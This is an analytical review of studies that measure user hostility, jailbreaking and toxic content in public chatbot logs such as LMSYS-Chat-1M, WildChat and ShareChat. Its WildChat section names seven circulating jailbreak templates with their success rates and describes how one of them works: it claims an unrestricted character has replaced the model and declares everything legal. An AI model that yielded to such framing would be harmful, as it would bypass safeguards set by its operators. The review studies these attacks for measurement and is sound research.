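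Removing repeated messages, as Schneider and colleagues did, would change what the figure measures, because it would drop both scripted messages and the most popular jailbreaks, however many people had used them. The 0.90% is a fair estimate of the share of logged messages in which users mistreat the assistant, but the share of users who do so could be much higher or lower.

Repeated prompts also make the results less certain than they look. Zeng and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if every turn were independent, and they acknowledge that this makes the intervals too narrow, particularly for jailbreaks. The precision check has the same problem if several of the 74 jailbreak flags that the judge examined were copies of one prompt, because its decisions on those copies would not be independent.

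The list works only in English, so the audit leaves out 222,547 conversations, or 22% of the corpus. The moderation labels cover those conversations, but the labels alone would give a harassment rate with no check on whom the users were attacking. The English figures don't show whether people writing in Portuguese, Russian or Chinese treated the chatbots better or worse than people writing in English did.

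The judge's lack of context could make the estimate too high or too low. A user might set up a role-play in one message and insult the chatbot's character in the next. Someone reading only the insult would count it as abuse of the assistant, although the audit's rules exclude role-play. "Do it anyway" after a refusal is pressure on the assistant, but on its own it looks like an ordinary instruction. The moderation labels have the same limitation because the classifier scored each message separately. Conversations average fewer than two user turns, so most user messages are opening messages with no earlier context. The problem therefore mainly affects longer conversations, where users have had more time to get angry.

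## Which models are abused in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and when

LMSYS-Chat-1M has the same kind of moderation label for all 25 of its models, so researchers can compare how users treated each one. Zeng and colleagues counted the English conversations in which at least one user turn had a harassment flag. They left out Claude 2, which had only 1,881 English conversations. These are the extremes among the other 24 models:

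| Lowest rates | | Highest rates | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.54% | FastChat-T5-3B | 7.21% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.56% | OASST-Pythia-12B | 4.89% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.70% | LLaMA-13B | 4.64% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77% | ChatGLM-6B | 4.28% |

The highest rate of abuse is about 13 times the lowest (95% confidence interval 10 to 18). Models that their developers had trained to be polite and refuse harmful requests tend to have lower rates. Two exceptions, at opposite ends of the range, are Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM-6B, which its developers had tuned for chat.

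By the audit's estimates, only about 13% of harassment flags mark attacks on the assistant, so a model's high harassment rate may mean that many people asked it for racist jokes. The ranking also depends on which label is counted. Among the seven models for which Zheng and colleagues published counts, Vicuna-33B had by far the highest rate of flagged user messages of any kind, but it isn't among the four models with the most flagged harassment, probably because its users mostly wanted erotica.

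### Before and after the first reply

A model's replies can't have provoked the first message of a conversation. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured harassment flags separately on first user turns and on turns that follow a reply:

| User turns | Lowest model | Highest model | Ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.20% | 7.03% | 35.8 | 1.14 |
| First turn, duplicates removed | – | – | 15.4 | 0.88 |
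| After a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 6.7 | 0.44 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the models' rates divided by their average. A model's rate typically differs from the average by about 114% of that average when the coefficient is 1.14, and by about 44% when it is 0.44.

The ratio of 35.8 is unreliable because the lowest rate comes from only six flagged messages to Llama-2-7B-chat. Repeated prompts also inflate it. Removing duplicate openings cuts the 775,572 first turns to 291,112 and more than halves the ratio, but the coefficient of variation is still twice that of later turns. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly in the users they attract, and that models with little safety training draw people who want toxic or explicit text from the first message.

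FastChat-T5-3B fits this well. A conversation with a flagged first turn counts as flagged, so a model's first-turn rate can't be higher than its conversation rate. Every other model has a conversation rate below 5%, so the 7.03% first-turn rate must belong to FastChat-T5-3B. About 97% of its flagged conversations were already flagged at the opening message, so its replies can't explain why it tops the list.

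It is less clear that the models attracted different people, because the same person could ask Claude for help with code and an unfiltered model for something racist. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two explanations.

The first message of a conversation also isn't always the user's first contact with the model. Someone who got explicit text from a model may open the next conversation with a similar request, and someone it refused may open with an insult. The model's earlier behaviour then contributes to the first-turn rate. The release has no user identifiers, so nobody can check how often this happened.

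The release doesn't record which conversations came from the website's mode with two anonymous, randomly picked models. Those conversations could have provided a cleaner comparison because users couldn't choose their models, so any difference in how they behaved after the replies would be due to the replies or to chance.

Hostility after a reply isn't purely a reaction to the model, since a user who came to provoke it may keep going whatever it answers. The split therefore shows that replies within a conversation caused little of the thirteenfold gap, but not how much hostility they caused.

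### From the first turn to the twelfth

Hostility also varies over the course of a conversation. To study this, Zeng and colleagues grouped the categories in their word list into families. The coercive family consists almost entirely of jailbreak orders and curt demands. The affective family covers profanity, insults, threats and identity hate.

| Share of user turns flagged | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 12 |
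|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Affective, all conversations | 0.84% | 0.77% | 1.25% |
| Affective, conversations with at least 12 user turns | – | 0.53% | 1.25% |

The 0.77% is calculated from the reported 63% rise between turns 2 and 12.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the early peak in coercion to users who arrive with a prepared jailbreak to test the model. The corpus contains many copies of the same jailbreak texts, which supports this explanation. A jailbreak stays in the conversation, so users don't need to paste it again, and the drop at turn 2 doesn't mean that they gave up.

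Affective flags become more common later in conversations, which suggests growing frustration. But the rate could also rise without anyone getting angrier, if calm users left early and hostile ones stayed. To rule this out, Zeng and colleagues followed only the conversations that reached at least twelve user turns. Both rows show 1.25% at turn 12 because every conversation with a twelfth turn is in this group. At turn 2, these conversations had a lower rate than conversations overall, so the rise within them is steeper.

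The change in which users stay therefore doesn't explain the rise, but a change in what the flags pick up might. Profanity accounts for nearly nine in ten affective flags, and only 11.5% of profanity flags were genuine. Many of the false ones come from erotica and role-play, which may well get cruder as a story goes on. The audit didn't measure precision separately for early and late turns, so it doesn't show whether the rise comes from angrier users or more explicit stories. Even at turn 1, before the user has any answer to be angry about, 0.84% of turns have an affective flag.

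Other studies make it plausible that users get more frustrated as a conversation goes on. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that user satisfaction mostly declined over coding conversations of three to five turns and seldom recovered. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. Conversations that reach a twelfth turn therefore probably include many that went badly, so their rate of hostility wouldn't apply to a typical chat.

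### Hostility after an apology

Zeng and colleagues also looked at how the model's reply relates to the user's next message. They searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "I was wrong". A language model judged 88% of a sample of 60 matches to be real apologies. Of the 721,020 replies in the corpus that were followed by a user message, 59,300 contained an apology.

The word list flagged 3.16% of user turns after an apology and 1.66% after other replies, a difference of about 15 turns per thousand. Zeng and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds of a flagged turn are 0.0326 after an apology and 0.0169 after other replies, a ratio of 1.9.

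Apologies also tend to occur in replies that differ in other ways, for example because they refuse the request. Logistic regression estimates the odds ratio while holding such differences constant:

| Held constant | Word list | Harassment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.94 | – |
| Refusal, hedging, reply length, turn number, conversation length | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| The same, and whether the user's previous turn had a flag | 1.25 | 1.64 |

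The last row matters because a user whose previous turn matched the word list had about 27 times the odds of matching it again. Apologies and further hostility are therefore associated partly because both are common in conversations that are already hostile. On the word list's figures, an odds ratio of 1.25 would mean about four extra flagged turns per thousand apologies, rather than 15.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the calculation separately for 23 models, and in 20 of them the odds of hostility were higher after an apology. The association also remained when they excluded refusals (1.62) or conversations with a jailbreak flag (1.52).

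The word list may inflate the association, because its patterns for demands include telling the model to stop apologising, which users are far more likely to do after an apology. But the odds ratio was 1.69 when Zeng and colleagues kept only the five categories with a precision of at least 30%, which exclude demands. The harassment labels, which don't depend on the word list, also show the association.

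These checks make it unlikely that the association is an artifact of one detector, but they don't show that users get angrier after an apology. About nine in ten of the corpus's flags in those five categories are for jailbreaks or sexual requests, and most harassment flags aren't attacks on the assistant. Many of the extra turns flagged as hostile may therefore come from users who didn't get what they asked for and tried again with a more explicit or forceful prompt.

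Even if apologies caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 890 flagged turns (15 extra per thousand apologies), or 7% of the total. About 85% of the flagged turns that follow a reply come after one with no apology.

### Why apologetic models get less hostility

Comparing models gives the opposite result. Models that apologise more often receive less harassment after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across the 24 models. Leaving out any one model keeps the correlation between −0.56 and −0.43. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.74 to −0.08.

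An invented example shows how both results can hold. Model A apologises in 30% of its replies and model B in 5%:

| | Replies | Followed by a hostile turn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, apology | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Model A, no apology | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Model B, apology | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Model B, no apology | 950 | 38 | 4% |

For both models, a hostile turn is twice as likely after an apology as after other replies. But model A, which apologises more, gets 13 hostile turns per thousand replies, while model B gets 42. Model B's users may be more hostile to begin with, or its answers may be worse. Pooling the two models' replies would hide the doubling, because the rates would then be 2.9% after an apology and 2.7% otherwise.

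In the comparison between models, those that apologize more are harassed less. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to training rather than to apologies calming users down. They suggest that frequent apologies are a sign of careful training, and that well-trained models attract calmer users and frustrate them less. Their data support the claim about frustration better than the claim about calmer users. If apologetic models attracted calmer users, first messages to them should also contain less harassment, but the correlation between a model's apology rate and first-turn harassment is only 0.05.

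### Whether apologies cause hostility

Zeng and colleagues suspect that apologies may sometimes make things worse. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and a model may learn from these to apologize quickly instead of solving the problem. In their sample, 56.6% of the real apologies came with a refusal or no useful answer. They make no causal claim and say that only an experiment could support one.

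A simpler explanation is that bad answers cause both the apologies and the hostility. For example, a user asks for code, then points out that it doesn't work. The chatbot apologises and offers another version that doesn't work either, and the user swears at it. The apology comes just before the hostility, but the code would still have been broken without the apology.

The regression can't rule this out because it doesn't measure answer quality. Controlling for the user's previous turn doesn't solve the problem, since a message like "that doesn't work" isn't hostile enough to be flagged. Leaving out refusals and jailbreaks doesn't solve it either, because ordinary conversations with wrong answers remain.

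How users react to a chatbot's apology may depend on whether it also solves their problem. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. The researchers think students value having a mistake acknowledged and corrected. In one exchange, however, ChatGPT apologised at every turn without producing working code, and the student kept reporting that it didn't work. In another, it said it couldn't see the images a student wanted it to compare, and the student replied with a one-word insult and left.

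This study is also small and observational, and it measures use rather than hostility. Students who rely on ChatGPT a lot may get more apologies because they run into more errors. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that apologies generally drive people away.

### The Stanford experiment

Researchers can avoid the problem of bad answers by controlling how the chatbot replies in an experiment. In 2020, Li and colleagues at Stanford tested eight reply strategies on offensive users of their Alexa Prize bot, using one strategy throughout each conversation.

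They had tried the same kinds of reply earlier on the bot, and *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) gives those results:

| The bot's reply | Offended again, earlier test | Offended again, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Declines politely | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Declines politely and changes the subject | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Declines politely, uses the user's name and changes the subject | 34.6% | 40.6% |
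| Points out that the remark is inappropriate and changes the subject | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Sympathises and changes the subject | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Asks why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |

In the later experiment, changing the subject halved the share of users who offended again and delayed those who did. Repeat offenses came after 7.3 turns on average, compared with 1.01 turns after a plain refusal.

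The sympathetic reply is the closest to an apology. In the sample script, the bot tells the user that it would talk about the topic if it could, and adds "Sorry to disappoint" before asking about their favourite musician. This did slightly better than politely declining and changing the subject (43.2% against 46.6%), but the difference wouldn't be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The reply combines sympathy with an apology, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of saying sorry. Still, the results don't suggest that an apology provokes users when the bot also offers another topic.

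The earlier test gives reason for caution about the size of the effect. Changing the subject made no clear difference in that test. Users offended again less often when the bot used their name in its refusal, at rates of 39.1% without a change of subject and 34.6% with one. About half offended again after a plain refusal, compared with nine in ten in the other study. The two studies used different rules for spotting offensive remarks, but neither study explains the gap. The bot could use a name only if the user had given one, and people who give their name to a chatbot may be less inclined to abuse it, which affects comparisons between replies with and without a name.

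For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the experiment is most relevant to what happens after a user has become offensive. It shows that a chatbot's reply can change what such a user does next, which the audit can only suggest. This is compatible with the finding that models differ mainly in whom they attract, because the audit's largest differences appear before the model has replied.

The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over, because more than half of the offensive remarks to the Stanford bot were sexual and its users wanted casual conversation. Asking about music might distract someone making crude remarks, but it would probably annoy a programmer whose code still doesn't run. A working answer may serve the same purpose for that user.

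The Stanford bot did apologize to users who were critical rather than offensive, which is closer to the situation in the audit, but neither paper reports how those users behaved afterwards.

Other experiments on apologies leave the same gap. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people to choose between a bare apology, one that explained the error and one that expressed empathy. Participants generally preferred the explanation. But they were judging a fictional user's conversations, every reply included an apology, and the study didn't measure hostility. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) tested bots that replied to people who had insulted someone on Reddit. It concludes that apologising on someone else's behalf doesn't work, but a chatbot that gives a bad answer is apologising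 for its own mistake.

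## Toxicity scores and jailbreak templates in WildChat

LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so researchers can't tell whether many people abuse chatbots occasionally or a few do it constantly. WildChat is better suited to that question because each conversation has a hashed IP address, a code that replaces the real address and lets researchers link conversations that probably came from the same user. However, nobody seems to have published a count of directed hostility in WildChat. The available figures are toxicity scores, which mostly reflect sexual text, and counts of seven popular jailbreak prompts.

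### How the conversations were collected

Zhao and colleagues set up two chat pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with one connected to GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other to GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. Visitors first had to accept an agreement on how the researchers could collect, use, share and keep their data, then confirm in a pop-up that the researchers could publish it. The released corpus has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 53% of the turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian.

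Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may attract people who want conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Links to the service also circulated on Reddit, so some subreddits may be overrepresented. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, says the service mostly drew developers and other people connected to the IT sector.

The consent notices may have made some users more restrained, as a similar arrangement seemed to do in De Angeli and Carpenter's small study. Judging by the amount of erotica in WildChat, the notices didn't inhibit everyone.

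### What the two classifiers flagged

Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI Moderation on both sides of the conversations:

| Flagged by | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

For user turns, these figures imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.49 between Detoxify and OpenAI Moderation. That is much higher than the 0.12 between the word list and the harassment labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M, probably because both classifiers look for toxic text. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. They give no counts, and they did not check whom the user was addressing.

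Detoxify's rate depends heavily on the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set very low, at 0.1, after some initial experiments. At this threshold, Detoxify flagged 2.80% of turns as insults. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* used Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 and found insults in 0.06% of WildChat's English user messages, a rate nearly 50 times lower. Both tools were trained on similar online comments, so the threshold probably explains much of the gap.

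The breakdown by category is:

| Detoxify | Share of turns | OpenAI Moderation | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 4.81% | Sexual | 5.93% |
| Obscene | 2.95% | Violence | 0.79% |
| Insult | 2.80% | Harassment | 0.70% |
| Threat | 0.46% | Hate | 0.14% |
| Identity attack | 0.38% | Self-harm | 0.05% |
| Severe toxicity | 0.37% | | |

Sexual content dominates in both, but the paper's figures for it don't quite match. According to the text, 88.51% of the user turns flagged by OpenAI Moderation were sexual, which would be 5.35% of all user turns. In the breakdown, sexual content makes up 5.93% of all user turns, or 98% of the flagged turns.

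One possible reason is that the breakdown also counts replies. Zhao and colleagues applied the same classifier to Dolly, a collection of 15,011 prompts and answers written by people. It flagged 0.00% of Dolly's prompts, but the breakdown lists 0.02% of Dolly's turns, or about three, as flagged for violence. Those flags presumably came from the answers. If the WildChat row works the same way, the 0.70% for harassment includes text that ChatGPT wrote, and the rate for users alone is lower.

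Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI Moderation flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zeng and colleagues found a rate of 3.65% across all English user turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sexual content accounts for the difference between the corpora, at 5.93% of turns in WildChat against 2.58% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Harassment and hate, the categories closest to hostility, together make up at most 0.84% of turns in WildChat, against 1.10% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The comparison is rough because nearly half of WildChat's turns aren't in English.

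### Why these are not rates of abuse

Neither classifier records whom a message targets. Zeng and colleagues estimate that only 8.1% of the turns flagged by the harassment labels alone in LMSYS-Chat-1M were aimed at the assistant. If the same share applied to WildChat's harassment flags, about 0.06% of turns would contain harassment of the assistant. This figure is only illustrative, because the share depends on what else a service's users write.

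Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, analysed more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Characters in stories insult and threaten each other, and a classifier may flag a request for such a scene as an insult or a threat.

The fiction also comes disproportionately from heavy users. Some asked for variations of the same story for months. One user revised a story about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations. That story is harmless, but a user who revised a violent one as often could add dozens of flags without ever being hostile to ChatGPT.

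User messages in WildChat are also longer, averaging 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Long messages often contain pasted text and have more room for a word that triggers a flag. Both classifiers can also miss instructions to ignore the rules. The total could therefore overstate or understate directed hostility, and the published data don't show by how much.

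### Seven jailbreak templates

Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks that were already circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent ones. They treated a jailbreak as successful if either classifier flagged the reply. The uses per user and the totals below are calculated from their counts:

| Template | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
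| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |
| Total | 9,845 | At most 1,297 | At least 7.6 | 52% |

The total number of users is a maximum because one person may have tried several templates.

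How common jailbreaking appears depends on the denominator. The 9,845 template uses make up 0.37% of WildChat's 2.64 million user turns. They occurred in at most 0.95% of conversations and came from at most 0.63% of IP addresses. If each of those users had pasted one template once, templates would have appeared in 0.05% of turns.

The Narotica users made up about one in a thousand users but accounted for 40% of the uses. Without them, the rate would fall from 0.37% to 0.23% of turns. They averaged 18.5 uses each, but a handful of people could have pasted the template hundreds of times.

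A jailbreak template works only within one conversation, so a person who writes erotica every evening has to paste it again each time. The number of uses therefore partly measures how often these people visited, and frequent use doesn't necessarily mean that someone was unusually aggressive.

The templates also mix kinds of hostility. The one that Zhao and colleagues print in full tells the model that an unrestricted character has replaced it, then gives detailed instructions for an explicit story. It combines coercive pressure with solicitation but contains no insult or threat. It also declares everything in the conversation legal, which is a form of deceptive framing.

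The low success rate of Do Anything Now may mean that ChatGPT had learned to resist it. But Do Anything Now is a general-purpose jailbreak, so its rate may instead be low because people used it to get answers that neither classifier would flag.

The user counts are also approximate, because they are based on IP addresses. A person whose address changes counts more than once, and people on a shared network may count as one.

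The 0.37% covers only seven templates, so it is a minimum for jailbreaks in general. The word list gives a similar rate, 0.35%, for jailbreak coercion in LMSYS-Chat-1M after correction for false flags, but that figure covers any wording that matches the list.

### What the open release leaves out

WildChat grew again in 2025 with the release of WildChat-4.8M, which has an open version and a full version that researchers must request. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the open version has 3.20 million conversations and omits 1.54 million toxic ones that the full version includes. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that the open version has 5.2 million turns from 1.8 million users in 76 languages, collected up to July 2025.

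The filter therefore removed about 32% of all conversations, three times the share of user turns that either classifier flagged in the first corpus. The two figures measure different things, because a single flagged message from the user or the chatbot can exclude a whole conversation. The rest of the gap could come from more erotica, a few very active users or automated traffic, but the totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

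Counting replies also makes the filter depend on how the model responds. In April and May 2023, ChatGPT's replies were flagged more often than users' messages. The rate fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June. The same borderline request was therefore more likely to get a conversation excluded in May than in August.

Both classifiers have categories for insults, so the filter should remove many of them, along with a great deal of harmless fiction. It leaves in hostility that uses inoffensive words, and may leave in some template jailbreaks. Neither classifier flagged the reply in about 1,970 of the 2,337 uses of Do Anything Now, so such a filter would keep those conversations in the open version unless the prompt or another message was flagged. A researcher who measured hostility in the open version would therefore greatly underestimate the rate of insults, and could wrongly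 conclude that almost all hostility is coercion.

Automated and repeated traffic is a further problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded IP addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses (fewer than 0.2%) but 677,000 conversations (21%). The study also found huge spikes in activity late in the period and used only data from before September 2024.

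Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, traced over 200,000 conversations to one repeated prompt that told the model to play a character in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. They suspect that someone was using the free service to run a bot that put several players' messages in the same conversation. In their random sample of 1,000 English conversations a month, this prompt appears in 1,654 conversations, all from April to July 2025, or about two in five of those sampled in that period. A monthly hostility rate for those months would largely reflect how players of one game talk to a bot, after the filter had removed their rudest exchanges.

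Ordinary prompts are repeated too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed 76% of new English conversations by filtering out those that contained frequently repeated seven-word sequences. Such a filter would also remove popular jailbreaks.

### Later annotations

Researchers have since added many kinds of labels to WildChat, but these studies don't count insults, anger, invented authority or emotional pressure aimed at ChatGPT. Zeng and colleagues suggest repeating their audit on logs like WildChat's.

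The closest attempt to measure how often users are rude to chatbots used WildChat only for testing. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, collected over two weeks in April and May 2026. The model labeled 0.9% of them rude to the AI. Average length ranged from 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, so if each rude conversation had only one rude message, about 0.1% of messages would be rude. Anthropic had already removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

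The researchers developed each label on ten random WildChat conversations, revising the instructions until the model agreed with people on all ten. That is a weak test of a label for rudeness. If rude conversations are as rare in WildChat as the 0.9% reported for Claude.ai, a random ten would contain none about 91% of the time, and a model that never detected rudeness would pass. The researchers then ran the labels on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that they didn't put almost everything in one category. That run presumably also produced a rate of rudeness for WildChat.

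Other studies measure politeness, which isn't the opposite of hostility. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) scored 15,881 long English conversations from WildChat on 32 markers of politeness. It combined swearing with positive and negative emotion into a single "affect" score, so an enthusiastic user and an abusive one can get similar scores. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to classify 20,000 English prompts as polite or non-polite. A neutral request could be classed as non-polite, so the share of non-polite prompts is a poor measure of abuse.

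*Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) comes closest to labelling users' claims about their identity. It divides 211,414 opening requests into the task, the context, the role the user gives the model and the remaining wording. The role label covers instructions such as "act as a lawyer". A user's claim to be a lawyer would probably be labelled as context, along with everything else the user says about the situation. The study is more useful for showing how unevenly people use the service. Only 2,092 of its 18,964 users were long-term users, but they wrote 28% of the requests, even after the researchers filtered out near-identical consecutive messages.

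Some annotation projects exclude the conversations most relevant to this report. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) labelled 100,000 English conversations for ways the AI had failed the user. Before sampling, the researchers dropped conversations that WildChat's metadata marks as adversarial or explicit, and those that ended in an immediate refusal. These filters make sense for studying everyday failures, but they exclude most jailbreak attempts and some of the situations most likely to make users angry.

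### Toxicity by language

Zhao and colleagues don't break their toxicity rates down by language. They also don't say which version of Detoxify they used, so it is unclear how well it handled the 47% of turns that aren't in English.

Creo (2024), in *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, compared 28 European languages using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M together. For each message, Creo took the highest score that OpenAI Moderation gave in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged these by language:

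| Language of user messages | Average highest score |
|---|---|
| English, Dutch, Swedish, Catalan | 0.05 |
| French, German | 0.04 |
| Spanish, Italian, Polish | 0.02 |
| Ukrainian | 0.006 |
| Greek | 0.005 |

These are average scores, not the share of messages flagged. An average of 0.05 could mean that one message in 20 scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, or that every message scored 0.05. The spread of the English scores suggests that the first is closer to the truth.

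The averages for smaller languages are based on few conversations. Another part of the study, which used conversations with at least two user messages, had only about 210 in Swedish and 120 in Catalan. One person who often asked for erotica could noticeably raise the average for either language.

Pooling the two corpora also affects the ranking. Before Creo's filtering, about three quarters of the French turns came from WildChat, compared with just under half of the English ones. WildChat has the higher rate of sexual content, so the French average partly reflects which service French speakers used. Creo also notes that the classifier may be biased across languages.

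Two other choices matter more for hostility. Creo excluded conversations that opened with fewer than five words, because short messages make it hard to identify the language, and this would remove conversations that opened with a brief insult. Creo also found that harassment scores differed significantly between languages, but the published averages combine every category of toxicity, so they don't show which languages had more harassment. Russian and Chinese, which together make up a quarter of WildChat's turns, were not among the 28 languages.

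## Shared-link and coding-agent corpora from 2025 and 2026

Visitors to the LMSYS and WildChat sites knew before they typed anything that researchers might publish their conversations. Newer corpora instead collect either conversations that users chose to make public afterwards or programmers' records of their work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands. Both kinds cover recent commercial products, but their labels describe toxic text, harmful content or the agent's mistakes, and none measures hostility toward the assistant.

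### Conversations that users shared by link

Many chatbot services let users create a public web link to a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for such links. They collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. These averaged 4.62 turns, compared with about two in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Yan and colleagues ran two tools on ShareChat: Detoxify with a threshold of 0.1, as Zhao and colleagues had done for WildChat, and OpenAI Moderation with its built-in thresholds. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns and OpenAI Moderation 2.9%. Yan and colleagues call both figures considerably lower than the rates for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they compare both with the older corpora's OpenAI Moderation rates. When the same tool is used for both corpora, WildChat's rates are about twice ShareChat's.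 ShareChat's OpenAI Moderation rate is close to the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues found in a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The platforms differ in how many conversations had at least one flagged user message:

| Platform | Conversations | Average turns | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 5.28 | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.41 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
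| Grok | 14,415 | 3.69 | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.92 | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 946 | 4.49 | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| All | 142,808 | 4.62 | 9.7% | 6.8% |

The overall rates per conversation are more than twice the rates per turn, and conversations with at least one flagged user message had about two on average (4.1% × 4.62 ÷ 9.7%).

Perplexity, an AI search engine, has by far the lowest share of flagged conversations, partly because its conversations are so short. Each flagged conversation contains at least one flagged message, so Detoxify flagged at least roughly 2.5% of Perplexity's user turns. The gap between that figure and the overall 4.1% is much smaller than the gap in conversation rates.

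Claude has the highest rate per user turn, at 5.6% by Detoxify, but an ordinary rate per conversation. The 5.6% represents only about 200 messages from fewer than 100 conversations, so a few long conversations could account for its top ranking.

Yan and colleagues also found that platforms with more toxic user messages had more toxic replies (a rank correlation of 0.90 by Detoxify), and they suggest that users and chatbots mirror each other. The correlation is based on only five platforms, and Claude's 946 conversations count as much as ChatGPT's 102,740. Users who ask for erotica and get it would produce the same pattern without any hostility.

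Detoxify's average threat score for user messages was 0.0019, so at most 0.4% of the messages could have scored 0.5 or higher, even if all the others scored zero. The average insult score was 0.0108, which limits the share scoring 0.5 or higher for insults to 2.2%. These limits include threats and insults that users quoted, requested or aimed at other people, and they cover only the 73% of messages in languages that Detoxify supports.

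ShareChat has no label for anger. In a separate analysis, a language model judged whether the chatbot had met each of the user's requests. It could mark a request "incomplete" because the user was frustrated, but also because of a refusal or a misunderstanding.

### What the sharetrawl labels describe

*sharetrawl*, a dataset on Hugging Face, extends ShareChat. In September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. About 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list, and the maintainers found the rest in web archives, code repositories, social media and forums.

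GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheap language model, scores every conversation for harm. Those scoring 5 or more go to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores them from 0 to 100 and lists the kinds of harm it finds. Conversations that Opus scores at 50 or more count as flagged, and 14,998 of 243,997 (6.15%) were.

To check the first step, the maintainers gave Opus 2,000 conversations that the cheap model had rejected. Opus flagged one, which implies about 76 missed conversations in the whole dataset, so the first step loses very little of what Opus would flag. This check doesn't show whether Opus is right, and the maintainers warn that no person has checked the labels.

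The rate was 10.37% for Grok, 7.31% for Claude, 4.13% for ChatGPT, 3.49% for Gemini and 2.28% for Perplexity. Grok accounts for a third of the conversations and 55% of the flagged ones. Without it, the overall rate would be 4.1%, so a different mix of platforms would change the overall rate even if users behaved the same way.

These are the largest category and the ones closest to mistreatment:

| Category | Conversations | Share of all scored conversations |
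|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 12,564 | 5.1% |
| Deception | 6,807 | 2.8% |
| Harassment, under three similar labels | At most 2,695 | At most 1.1% |
| Jailbreak | 1,173 | 0.5% |

A conversation can have several labels, and more than four in five of the flagged conversations are labelled as misinformation, which may explain why Grok stands out here. In ShareChat, where the tools measured toxic wording, Grok's users had almost the same Detoxify rate as ChatGPT's. Yan and colleagues also found that Grok cited posts on the social network X far more than any other source, so its answers may repeat more rumours.

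The labels don't show who harasses or deceives whom. Both models take the whole conversation as input, including the chatbot's replies, and the published description doesn't define the categories or tie them to one side. "Deception" could mean that the user lied to the chatbot, asked it to write a scam email, or got a false answer from it. Only the first is deceptive framing. False answers probably account for many of the 6,807, since misinformation is so common in the dataset and the maintainers built it partly to study harmful output. That figure also can't be read as a count of lies that worked.

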